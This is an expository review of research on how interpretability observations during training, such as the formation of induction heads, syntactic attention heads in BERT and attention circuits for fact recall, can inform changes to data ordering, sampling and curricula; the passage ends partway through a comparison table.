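# Using interpretability findings to redesign data ordering and training curricula

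## What data order controls and what can be seen inside a model during training

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Most of this research is on finished models, but some researchers study models during training and record when particular internal mechanisms appear and which texts seem to bring them about. Some researchers have used such records to change the training data by adding or removing texts, repeating some more often, or moving them to another point in the run. Here, a prescription is a specific change to the data or its timing derived from an observation of a model's internals.

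Developers usually choose training data without examining the model's internals. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Allen Institute for AI chose data for a family of language models by training small trial models, of at most one billion parameters, and comparing their test scores. Such comparisons show which data gave better scores, but not why. They are also noisy, since models that small perform at chance on many tests of mathematics and code. Measuring an internal mechanism might give an earlier or more specific signal, though that has to be shown case by case.

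### Pretraining, checkpoints and post-training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each weight (the model's adjustable numbers) would alter that average, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. The program then repeats the process with the next batch.

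A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Researchers can watch a mechanism form by taking the same measurement on successive checkpoints, but they depend on developers to save and publish them. Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs together with the data. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. Midtraining followed on 100 billion tokens of selected text richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then training continued on 50 or 100 billion tokens of a mixture with many long documents. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar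 release, with checkpoints from every major stage.

### Mixture, order and schedule

The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of text in training, for example nine parts web text to one part mathematics. Data order is when each text enters training. Developers usually make only one pass over a pretraining corpus, so the order determines which examples shape each stage of the model's development. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes this point and adds that curricula, which are planned changes in order or mixture during training, have had mixed results. Order can matter even when the texts stay the same. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models trained on a curriculum's texts in shuffled order scored lower than models trained on them in the planned order.

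The training schedule includes the learning rate, which changes over the run. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the rate climbed over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then fell smoothly to a tenth of that. Text that arrives near the end of such a run therefore moves the weights much less than it would have at the peak. Moving a text later in training changes both the stage of development at which the model trains on it and the size of the updates it causes.

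*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows how large this confound can be. The experiments took a model of 630 million parameters that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on about 21 billion more, a fixed share of which was mathematics. Write $\gamma(t)$ for the fraction of mathematics in the batch at step $t$, $T$ for the number of steps and $\alpha$ for the overall share. Every schedule under comparison satisfied

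$$\int_0^T \gamma(t)\,dt = \alpha T,$$

so that all of them used the same amount of mathematics and differed only in when they used it. With a share of 10%, one schedule might save all the mathematics for the last tenth of the run, while another mixed it half and half with web text over the last fifth. When the learning rate fell throughout the run, mixing the mathematics in earlier gave the lower final loss on mathematics. With a constant learning rate the ranking reversed, and the pure block at the end did best among the two-stage schedules. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) points the same way on a smaller scale. Raising the share of curated text over the final 10% of training gave the best score of four configurations when the learning rate stayed level until that point and then dropped quickly. The same change scored slightly below no change at all when the rate had been falling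 gradually from early on.

A finding that some text "works better early" thus holds, in the first instance, for the learning-rate schedule under which someone found it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which its layers read and add to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

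$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its part. Because each step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that the components have written so far. Researchers can therefore separate one component's contribution from the rest. The values in the stream, and the outputs of the components, go by the general name of activations.

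The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at the current and every earlier position. It gives a large attention weight to positions whose keys match the query well, then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position. The feed-forward layers (the MLP term in the equation) transform the information at each position separately, and much of a model's retrieval of facts seems to happen in them. A circuit is a set of such components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

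### Reading and disturbing activations

A linear probe is the simplest way to test what a model's activations encode. A researcher records activations on labeled texts, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. High accuracy on new sentences means that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can extract, but the model may not use it.

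Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out which components it uses. In ablation, they disable a component and measure the damage. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between replacing the component's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, and with its output from a different input. Zeros are the crudest choice because they can push the model into states that never occur in normal operation, so some of the damage may come from the method rather than the loss of the component.

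Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on another input. In the procedure set out in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the researcher picks a clean prompt, on which the model behaves as wanted, and a corrupted version of it, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, stores the activations from the clean run, and then reruns the corrupted prompt with one component's output replaced by its stored value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the country. The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment can detect.

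Probes, ablations and patches all take some effort at each checkpoint. For attention heads with a known function, a head score is easier to use. It measures how closely a head's attention follows the expected pattern. The best-known head score is the one for induction heads.

### The induction head

A reader who sees "Ana Ruiz met Ana" will expect "Ruiz" next, even if they have never heard of Ana Ruiz. An induction circuit makes the same prediction using two attention heads in different layers.

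The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information from there into the current position. The position of "Ruiz" then holds the token's own identity and the information that "Ana" came just before. The induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second "Ana". Its query matches positions preceded by "Ana", so it attends to "Ruiz" and copies that token's identity into the current position, which raises the probability of "Ruiz" as the next token. The same mechanism predicts B after A B … A for any pair of tokens A and B.

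Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined the induction head by its behaviour on random tokens repeated once, where no memorised phrase can help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. The first requirement gives the prefix-matching score. In the form that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use, one takes a random sequence of $n$ tokens, usually 50, repeats it, and averages over the second copy:

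$$\mathrm{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_h\big(i,\; i-(n-1)\big),$$

where $\alpha_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$. A score near 1 means that almost all of the head's attention goes to the right place.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's improvement from material in its prompt without any change to its weights, as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The gap was below 0.15 early in training, jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of the run in models of very different sizes. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the otherwise smooth training loss curve showed a small bump. Models with a single layer, which cannot chain two heads, showed none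 of these changes.

Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which performs the previous-token head's function within one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than they had without the change. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run ablations on their large models, so the evidence there remained correlational.

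Later work on small models explains some of the abruptness. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label images from two labelled examples. The loss plateaued, then fell suddenly. During the plateau, the model had learned only to choose between the two labels in the examples, so its accuracy was 50%. They identified three subcircuits by holding chosen activations fixed throughout training, and each subcircuit developed smoothly. The sudden fall seems to come from their interaction, since the matching and copying steps are of little use without each other.

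The timing is fairly predictable. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of training tokens at which induction heads form as

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38},$$

with $B$ the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the length of each sequence in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens this works out at about 46 million tokens. Predictions and observations correlated at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Frequent repetition of word pairs in the text strengthened the heads without shifting when they appeared. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved for a stripped-down transformer that formation time grows with the square of the context length, whereas in the fit to natural text a longer context means fewer updates. The settings probably account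 for the difference. The stripped-down model learns from one answer at the end of each sequence, while a language model learns from every token and meets more repetitions in a longer text.

All this happens so early in training that Aoyama and colleagues found only one public family of models, Pythia, with checkpoints early enough to show it. The older OLMo models had already trained on 4 billion tokens by their first saved checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several open families but samples only about twenty checkpoints per model over up to the first trillion tokens, which is enough to track many skills but far too coarse for induction heads.

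### From observation to changed data

An attempt to turn such observations into better training data has five steps.

1. Observe a mechanism forming across checkpoints.
2. Guess which data drives its formation.
3. Change the data: what goes in, how often, or when.
4. Check that the mechanism changed as predicted.
5. Check that the model's behaviour changed as intended.

Barez and colleagues propose a similar cycle for use during a live run. Developers would monitor a chosen quantity, set an acceptable range in advance, intervene when the quantity leaves that range, and then test again. They report that no published system runs the whole cycle at scale, although studies have demonstrated individual steps. For instance, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the formation of induction heads to particular training samples and alters it by changing those samples.

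Checks on mechanism and behaviour can disagree, and one reason is that a mechanism can start forming before behaviour changes. A small network learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, as on a clock face) may master its training examples early but stay near chance on new ones for a long time before it suddenly generalises. The circuit responsible grows gradually throughout that plateau, so a behavioural test halfway through would miss it. The choice of measure can also produce a lag. Aoyama and colleagues saw accuracy on repeated sequences rise slightly later than the head scores, and accuracy does not change when the right token climbs from last place to second.

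Redundancy among heads makes the effects of a data change harder to interpret. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest induction head from their trained model, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, because weaker heads compensated. Had they kept only that head in its layer, accuracy would still have been about 98%. A data change that weakens one head may therefore leave behaviour unchanged, and a study that tracks only the strongest head could conclude that the model has lost an ability when other heads have taken over.

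Behaviour can also improve without the mechanism under study. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares models that start from the weights of a "donor" trained on other material. When the donor was trained on English text, the early advantage over an ordinary start rose and fell with induction heads. With a donor trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matched brackets, the advantage peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models had formed induction heads.

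## Delaying an early grammar circuit

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to watch a mechanism form and then alter training in response. They changed the loss function on a schedule to delay an attention pattern that tracks grammar, and the model was slightly better for part of the run. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, cite this work as control through the training data, but the texts were the same in every condition.

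### Scoring attention against grammar

The model was BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens from the text on both sides. This makes it a masked language model, unlike decoders, which predict the next token.

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which every word but one depends on another word, its parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "builds". In a trained BERT, some attention heads each concentrate on one kind of dependency, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

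To score it, they took each head $h$ in layer $l$ and guessed the parent of word $x_i$ as the word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction:

$$f_{h,l}(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\, \max\big(\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij},\, \alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}\big),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$. For each type of relation they kept the head with the most correct guesses. The share of words whose parent these chosen heads identify is the unlabeled attachment score. Since the scorer already knows which relation it is looking for, a high score means that specialised heads exist but, as with a probe, not that the model uses them.

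### Structure first, ability later

Chen and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. For example, one might use "themselves" after a plural subject where the other uses "himself". The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score.

They defined a break in a curve $f$ as the step $t$ at which its slope increases most, that is, where

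$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

is largest. In all three of their runs, the loss fell steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy had its own break later, while the loss was still falling. Both breaks remained when they replaced the accuracy scores with continuous measures, so a pass mark did not create them.

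Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, have since seen the structure appear sharply in a smaller BERT when they varied dataset size instead of training length and averaged over five runs. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) also reports a delayed gain in grammatical ability alongside changes in where certain heads attend. Neither study tried to delay the formation of the heads.

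The order of the breaks suggests that the heads make the grammatical ability possible, but variation between finished models does not support this. Among 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the attachment score and either loss or BLiMP accuracy, so they needed to intervene during training to test this link.

### Promoting and suppressing the structure

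They added a penalty to the ordinary loss $L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$:

$$L(x) = L_{\mathrm{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i,x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i,x_j)=\max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}+\max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}.$$

$D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words in any head, summed over both directions. When $\lambda$ is positive, attention between grammatically linked words raises the loss, so training suppresses it. A negative $\lambda$ promotes this attention, and zero restores normal training. The method needs a grammatical analysis of the training text, which Chen and colleagues obtained from an automatic parser.

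They compared an unmodified model with one in which they promoted the structure throughout, one in which they suppressed it throughout, and a series in which they suppressed it early and then set $\lambda$ to zero. The best of that series had 3,000 steps of suppression. After 100,000 steps, with standard errors over three runs, the results were:

| Condition | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
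|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which each model received some further training before the test.

Permanently suppressing the structure worsened every measure, and grammar did not recover. By 300,000 steps the suppressed model had almost caught up with the baseline on GLUE (0.73 against 0.74), but its BLiMP accuracy was 0.62 against 0.75. This is the best evidence in the study that the structure matters for grammar, although the BLiMP figures at that point have standard errors of 0.05. Promoting the structure did not help either, leaving BLiMP accuracy at 0.74 and making the loss far worse.

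Early suppression significantly improved only the loss, which was 0.02 lower than the unmodified model's. This means the model gave the correct hidden token about 2% more probability on average.

### The case for a competing strategy

Chen and colleagues tried early suppression because of a result from the model with permanent suppression. Its loss dropped sharply at around step 6,000, well before the unmodified model's did, and it was briefly ahead of both the unmodified and the promoted model. They inferred that it had found another useful strategy, which the grammar heads normally crowd out.

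They think this strategy relies on the general content of a passage more than on local grammar. The suppressed model first improved at predicting hidden words from long stretches of context, and only later from short ones. Its attention also depended less on the distance between words. Neither observation identifies a circuit, and they acknowledge that attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

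The argument rests on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions first. Once a simple function has reduced the loss, the remaining errors may put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Delaying the simple function gives the better one time to develop. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why curricula that start with easy text rarely help at large scale, since easy text would entrench simple strategies. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data.

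The evidence for a benefit is weak. The researchers chose to suppress the circuit for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000, then reported that same loss, which favours the chosen model. The difference was only 0.02 with three runs per condition, so even a small bias could explain much of it. By step 300,000 both losses were 1.55 and no significant advantage remained. Early suppression therefore at best made the model improve sooner. They also report no control that penalised attention between unrelated words, so some of the gain could come from disrupting early attention in general.

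Timing is also difficult. Models did worst on every measure when suppression ended during the transition, at around step 6,000. When it ended later, the damage was smaller, but the attachment score never made its usual jump. The best and worst times to stop were only about 3,000 steps apart in a run of 100,000. Chen and colleagues could locate the period to avoid because they had also trained a model with suppression throughout. A developer would have to do the same, at least up to the transition.

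It is also unclear what the penalty removes. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the attention pattern of induction heads in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). The head scores fell, but the model still copied repeated sequences because it had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. In BERT, the penalty used by Chen and colleagues did reduce grammatical accuracy, so it affected more than the score. But they accept that it may have removed something broader than the heads it targeted.

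Attention heads that matter during training may matter less by the end of it. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) took the four heads in GPT-2 small that link verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to a different noun. The model's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means it treats the true subject as the subject and 0 means it treats the other noun as the subject. If the heads controlled the interpretation, the score should have fallen below 0.5. One explanation they offer is that the heads influenced the model more earlier in training. They could not test this because GPT-2 has no public checkpoints from during training.

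### Critical periods

The timing of a delay matters far more if the delay can do permanent damage than if the model later catches up. A critical learning period is a stretch of training, usually early, whose effects later training does not undo. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work established that these periods occur early in the training of deep networks but did not identify exactly when.

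Chen and colleagues are inconsistent on whether they found a critical period. In their introduction, they suggest that the transition near step 6,000 closes one for the grammar heads. Elsewhere they write that the model learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as it can, which would rule out a critical period, and they conclude that the effect does not hold over longer training. The results fit a narrower reading, in which a short delay has no lasting effect on quality but a long one prevents the normal jump in structure, at least within the steps they trained for.

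Some models show no critical period where one might be expected. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) varied when speech models first received a second language. People generally find a second language harder the later they start, but the models tended to distinguish its sounds better when they started later.

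Li and Sreedhar tested timing by changing the training data itself, using an 11.5-million-parameter decoder. Trained on web text, the model learned to continue a sentence about a girl with "she", reaching 94% accuracy by step 925. By step 3,500 its accuracy was near zero, because the more common "he" had displaced the rule. Adding supporting sentences did not bring the rule back, even at three times the density that sustains it in a corpus of children's stories. Concentrating the added sentences before the collapse did not help either. None of three runs recovered; only one kept the rule while the extra sentences lasted, and it lost the rule afterwards. A rule learned early can therefore disappear if the rest of the data favours a competing pattern.

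### Strategies that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues describe strategies that cooperate as well as compete. They again trained two-layer transformers to label an image from two labelled examples, one of which always showed the same character as that image, but this time each character kept its label throughout training. The network could copy the label of the matching example, which is in-context learning, or recall the character's label from its weights and look for that label in the prompt. In-context learning appeared first and later gave way to recall.

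The two strategies competed for the heads in the first layer but used nearly the same second layer. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels between prompts so that recall could not work, the network's learning plateaued for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it second-layer weights from a completed ordinary run. Blocking recall had slowed learning because recall also helps build the second layer that both strategies use.

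They captured this in a small model with four vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

Stars mark the target values. In-context learning uses the vector $a$, recall uses $d$, and both strategies need $b$ and $c$. The last term penalizes keeping $a$ and $d$ together. If $\mu$ is above zero, in-context learning cannot bring the loss to zero, so the slower recall strategy eventually replaces it. If $\mu$ is zero, whichever strategy forms first can stay.

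This suggested a change to the data. In the original prompts, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made matching harder. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing instead, in-context learning persisted. The change also worked in a 12-layer transformer, though in-context learning had only partly faded there without it. Unlike the BERT experiment, this work derived a change to the data from an account of the mechanism and then tested it, although the task is still far from ordinary text.

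*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked seven Pythia models during training and found that induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates, at about step 16,000. The paper argues that function-vector heads develop out of induction heads. If so, delaying induction heads might also delay function-vector heads.

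*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes an early mechanism that temporarily lowers accuracy on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared once, not the one that has appeared twice. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter Pythia was right only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, because some attention heads copied the repeated name before a head that suppresses it had matured. Ordinary training then fixed the problem, which suggests that a harmful early mechanism is not enough reason to intervene.

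### Suppression in larger decoders

No published study appears to have suppressed an early mechanism in a modern language model and then released it, as the BERT experiment did. Wang and Murfet delayed induction heads by reweighting tokens, but in a model with 3 million parameters. The nearest work at a larger scale is by Şahin and colleagues, who suppressed copying throughout training in decoders with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

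In one experiment, the loss excluded every token that an induction head could predict from an earlier matching pair, 31.7% of the total. This is closer to changing the data than a penalty on attention would be, because it determines which tokens the model learns to predict. At step 5,000, the 1-billion-parameter model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 93.5%, so the drop depended on which tokens were excluded. Only one of the model's 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at any point in training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

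The suppressed model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, at about the same time as the ordinary model. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt never included the correct answer, the suppressed model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. The larger suppressed model also led, 30.3% to 18.4%.

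These results are compatible with competition, since a model that copies less may rely more on other strategies. They count against the idea that this kind of in-context learning requires the sudden formation of induction heads. They do not show whether a temporary delay would keep the benefit, because the suppression never ended and the model remained poor at copying, which is useful in ordinary text.

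## Shortening the plateau before a model learns facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tried to make a circuit form earlier by changing the data, whereas Chen and colleagues had tried to hold one back by changing the loss. They trained a small model on facts about invented people and found a long plateau in the loss on those facts. They traced the plateau to attention circuits that had not yet formed, so they proposed training on facts about a few people first, then on facts about everyone. This worked well on the invented biographies, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on ordinary pretraining text.

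### A dataset of invented people

Each person in the dataset has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. Zucchet and colleagues drew the values at random from lists, such as a list of 800 cities, so no fact follows from another. A biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order, and each sentence uses one of 25 templates. Each person appears many times during training, each time in a newly generated biography. For each person and attribute, the researchers kept five templates for testing, so the model cannot pass the test by remembering a sentence.

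Every template gives the name and the kind of attribute before the value, as in "Marta Inez Olsen holds a degree in Chemistry". The loss on "Chemistry" therefore measures recall directly, at any checkpoint. The attribute loss adds up the losses on the tokens of each value and averages over the six attributes. A model that knew how common each value is, but nothing about individuals, would score

$$L_0=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{a=1}^{6}\ln K_a,$$

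where $K_a$ is the number of possible values of attribute $a$, all equally likely. The 100 degree subjects contribute $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and the average over all six attributes works out at about 6.8. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

The model was a decoder with eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings. In the standard run, it trained for 16,000 steps on batches of 128 biographies. With 64,000 people, each person came up about 32 times.

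### Three phases of learning

In a very short first phase, the model learned which values are possible, and its loss fell to $L_0$. In the second phase the loss stayed there, and the model could predict that a city comes next, but not which one. In the third phase the loss fell again as the model learned facts about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same pattern with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network, which carries information along the text without attention heads.

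The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, from 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the model seems to need a roughly fixed number of biographies per person before it makes progress. This may be partly statistical, since the model cannot tell from a single biography that Olsen's subject is always chemistry.

Larger models trained on natural text also learn in phases. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports three phases in a related task, comparing entities, and the same phases in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its controlled experiments show that the composition of the data determines which phases appear and when.

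### Why missing attention stalls learning

The model recalls the subject of Olsen's degree in several steps. Attention in the first layer combines the three parts of her name at the last token of the name. The feed-forward layers at that position then retrieve the information about her stored in the weights and add it to the residual stream. When the model has to predict the word after "a degree in", attention in a late layer retrieves the subject from the name.

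Training sends corrections along the same route in reverse. If the model wrongly predicts "Law", the correction should travel back through the late attention layer to the name tokens, where the feed-forward layers could store the right answer. Early in training, that attention is weak or points elsewhere, so much of the correction lands on words such as "holds" and "degree", which are the same for everyone, and little reaches the name. The feed-forward layers therefore store hardly any facts, and the loss stays flat.

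*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account from experiments with Pythia. During the plateau, the model has finished learning about the template words but has only begun to learn about the people. Its answers cluster by template, which suggests that it relies on the template and does not use the name.

### Lending a model its attention

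If missing attention causes the plateau, a model that starts with good attention patterns should skip it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a reference model and saving it at several points. They trained a second model from the same initial weights, but throughout training they replaced its attention weights in every layer with those a saved reference model computed on the same text. The second model still had to learn everything else, including the facts.

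The second model had no plateau when it used the reference model's attention from after the plateau. Attention from later in the plateau generally helped more than attention from earlier in it. But attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was worse than attention from an untrained model. By then the reference model had learned to attend more to the words that identify the kind of attribute and less to the name. This resembles the competition that Chen and colleagues proposed for BERT, although here ordinary training overcomes it.

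The experiment is good evidence that attention is the bottleneck, but it replaces attention in all layers at once, so it does not isolate a circuit. To narrow this down, Zucchet and colleagues measured where the model attended during ordinary training. Attention within the name formed in a few hundred steps, while attention from the predicted value back to the name rose throughout the plateau. This suggests that the late retrieval step is the slow part. They acknowledge that this analysis is only correlational and does not measure what the heads output.

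### From the circuit to a schedule

The circuit that fetches Olsen's subject should also work for other people's, since only the stored facts differ. A model could therefore form the circuit while training on a small group, where each person comes up often and the plateau is short, and then use it to learn about everyone. The group cannot be too small, or the model will overfit to it.

Keeping a few people common for the whole run is a simpler way to get a similar effect. Zucchet and colleagues sampled person $i$ with probability

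$$P(i)\propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ everyone is equally likely to be sampled, and a larger $\alpha$ favours the people at the top of the list. The plateau was shortest for values between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Larger values lengthened it again, probably because of overfitting.

The skewed sampling that shortens the plateau also slows learning afterward. With $\alpha=0.7$ in the standard run, the most common person would appear about 23,000 times and the rarest about 10 times, instead of 32 times each under uniform sampling. Once the circuit exists, the model learns the rare people slowly, and they make up most of the population, so uniform sampling is better at that stage. The best exponent for the final loss therefore depends on how much of the run the plateau would otherwise take up. It rises with more people and falls with more training steps.

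A warm-up schedule avoids the compromise by changing the distribution partway through. The model first trains on a subset of people, sampled uniformly, and then on the whole population. The biographies are equally difficult throughout, whereas an ordinary curriculum moves from easy to hard examples. Zucchet and colleagues tried subsets of 2,000 to 32,000 people and several lengths for the first stage. The best warm-up beat the best fixed power law, which beat uniform sampling. The gains were largest when there were many people and the model was only starting to learn their facts by the end of the run.

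In their most informative comparison, which used 128,000 people, the model with a warm-up recalled 94.92% of attributes. To check whether the gain came simply from having fewer people to learn, they trained another model on only 83,000 people. It recalled 97.72% of those people's attributes, but this was only 63.26% of the attributes for all 128,000, so the warm-up did much more than concentrate training on part of the data.

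The effect is large, but the evidence has gaps. The comparisons of data distributions used one random seed per setting, and each reported schedule was the best from a grid search. For 128,000 people, the best setting was at the edge of the grid, so a better schedule may exist outside it. The runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, which can affect when in training a text helps most.

Zucchet and colleagues report how the warm-up affects loss and accuracy. Their closest check on the mechanism was a separate experiment in which they trained a model on eight groups of people in turn. Useful attention patterns formed early, as they had predicted for smaller populations, and new groups became easier to learn as training went on. Both results support the idea that the circuit transfers between people.

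When a trained model continued training on new people only, its recall of the old ones fell sharply within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns hardly changed. Mixing in biographies of the old people only partly reduced this loss. A warm-up avoids the problem because the second stage still includes the first group of people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest going further and using synthetic data early in pretraining, since the model does not retain the facts it sees before the plateau ends.

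### Why repetition helps attention form

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model to explain how repetition shortens a plateau. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ components, and the answer depends only on the last one. The model has to learn where to attend and how to turn that vector into the answer. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector receives only $1/T$ of the attention and the training signal is weak. As the model gets better at transforming the vector, attending to it becomes more useful, and more attention speeds up learning of the transformation. The loss therefore plateaus and then drops sharply.

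Now suppose that the last position holds the same fixed vector in a fraction $p$ of the sequences and a random one in the rest. The length of the plateau is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

For $d=64$, repeating one vector half the time cuts the plateau to about a quarter of its length. The model quickly learns what to do with that vector, which strengthens attention to its position, which then helps with all the other vectors. Something similar may happen with a small group of people. Each person appears often enough for the model to store a few facts despite weak attention, and those facts make attending to names useful.

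Even in this simplified model, the benefit is temporary, and repetition slows learning in the long run. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues also trained small transformers to return the value paired with a given key in the prompt, a task an induction head can do. This ability emerged up to four times sooner when the relevant key appeared more often within a prompt, and up to twice as soon when two keys were more common across prompts. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, that failed on prompts without repetition.

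### When more diversity helps

Other experiments seem to disagree about whether repetition or diversity is better. They vary different things:

| What the researchers varied | What stayed fresh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Wording of the biographies | Fewer people shorten the plateau |
| Number of distinct arithmetic problems | Nothing within the repeated set | Moderate repetition speeds learning or makes it possible |
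| Number of random processes that generate the text | Sequences from each process | Few processes lead to recall of those processes, many to general inference |
| Number of kinds of function | The function in each prompt | More kinds shorten the plateau |

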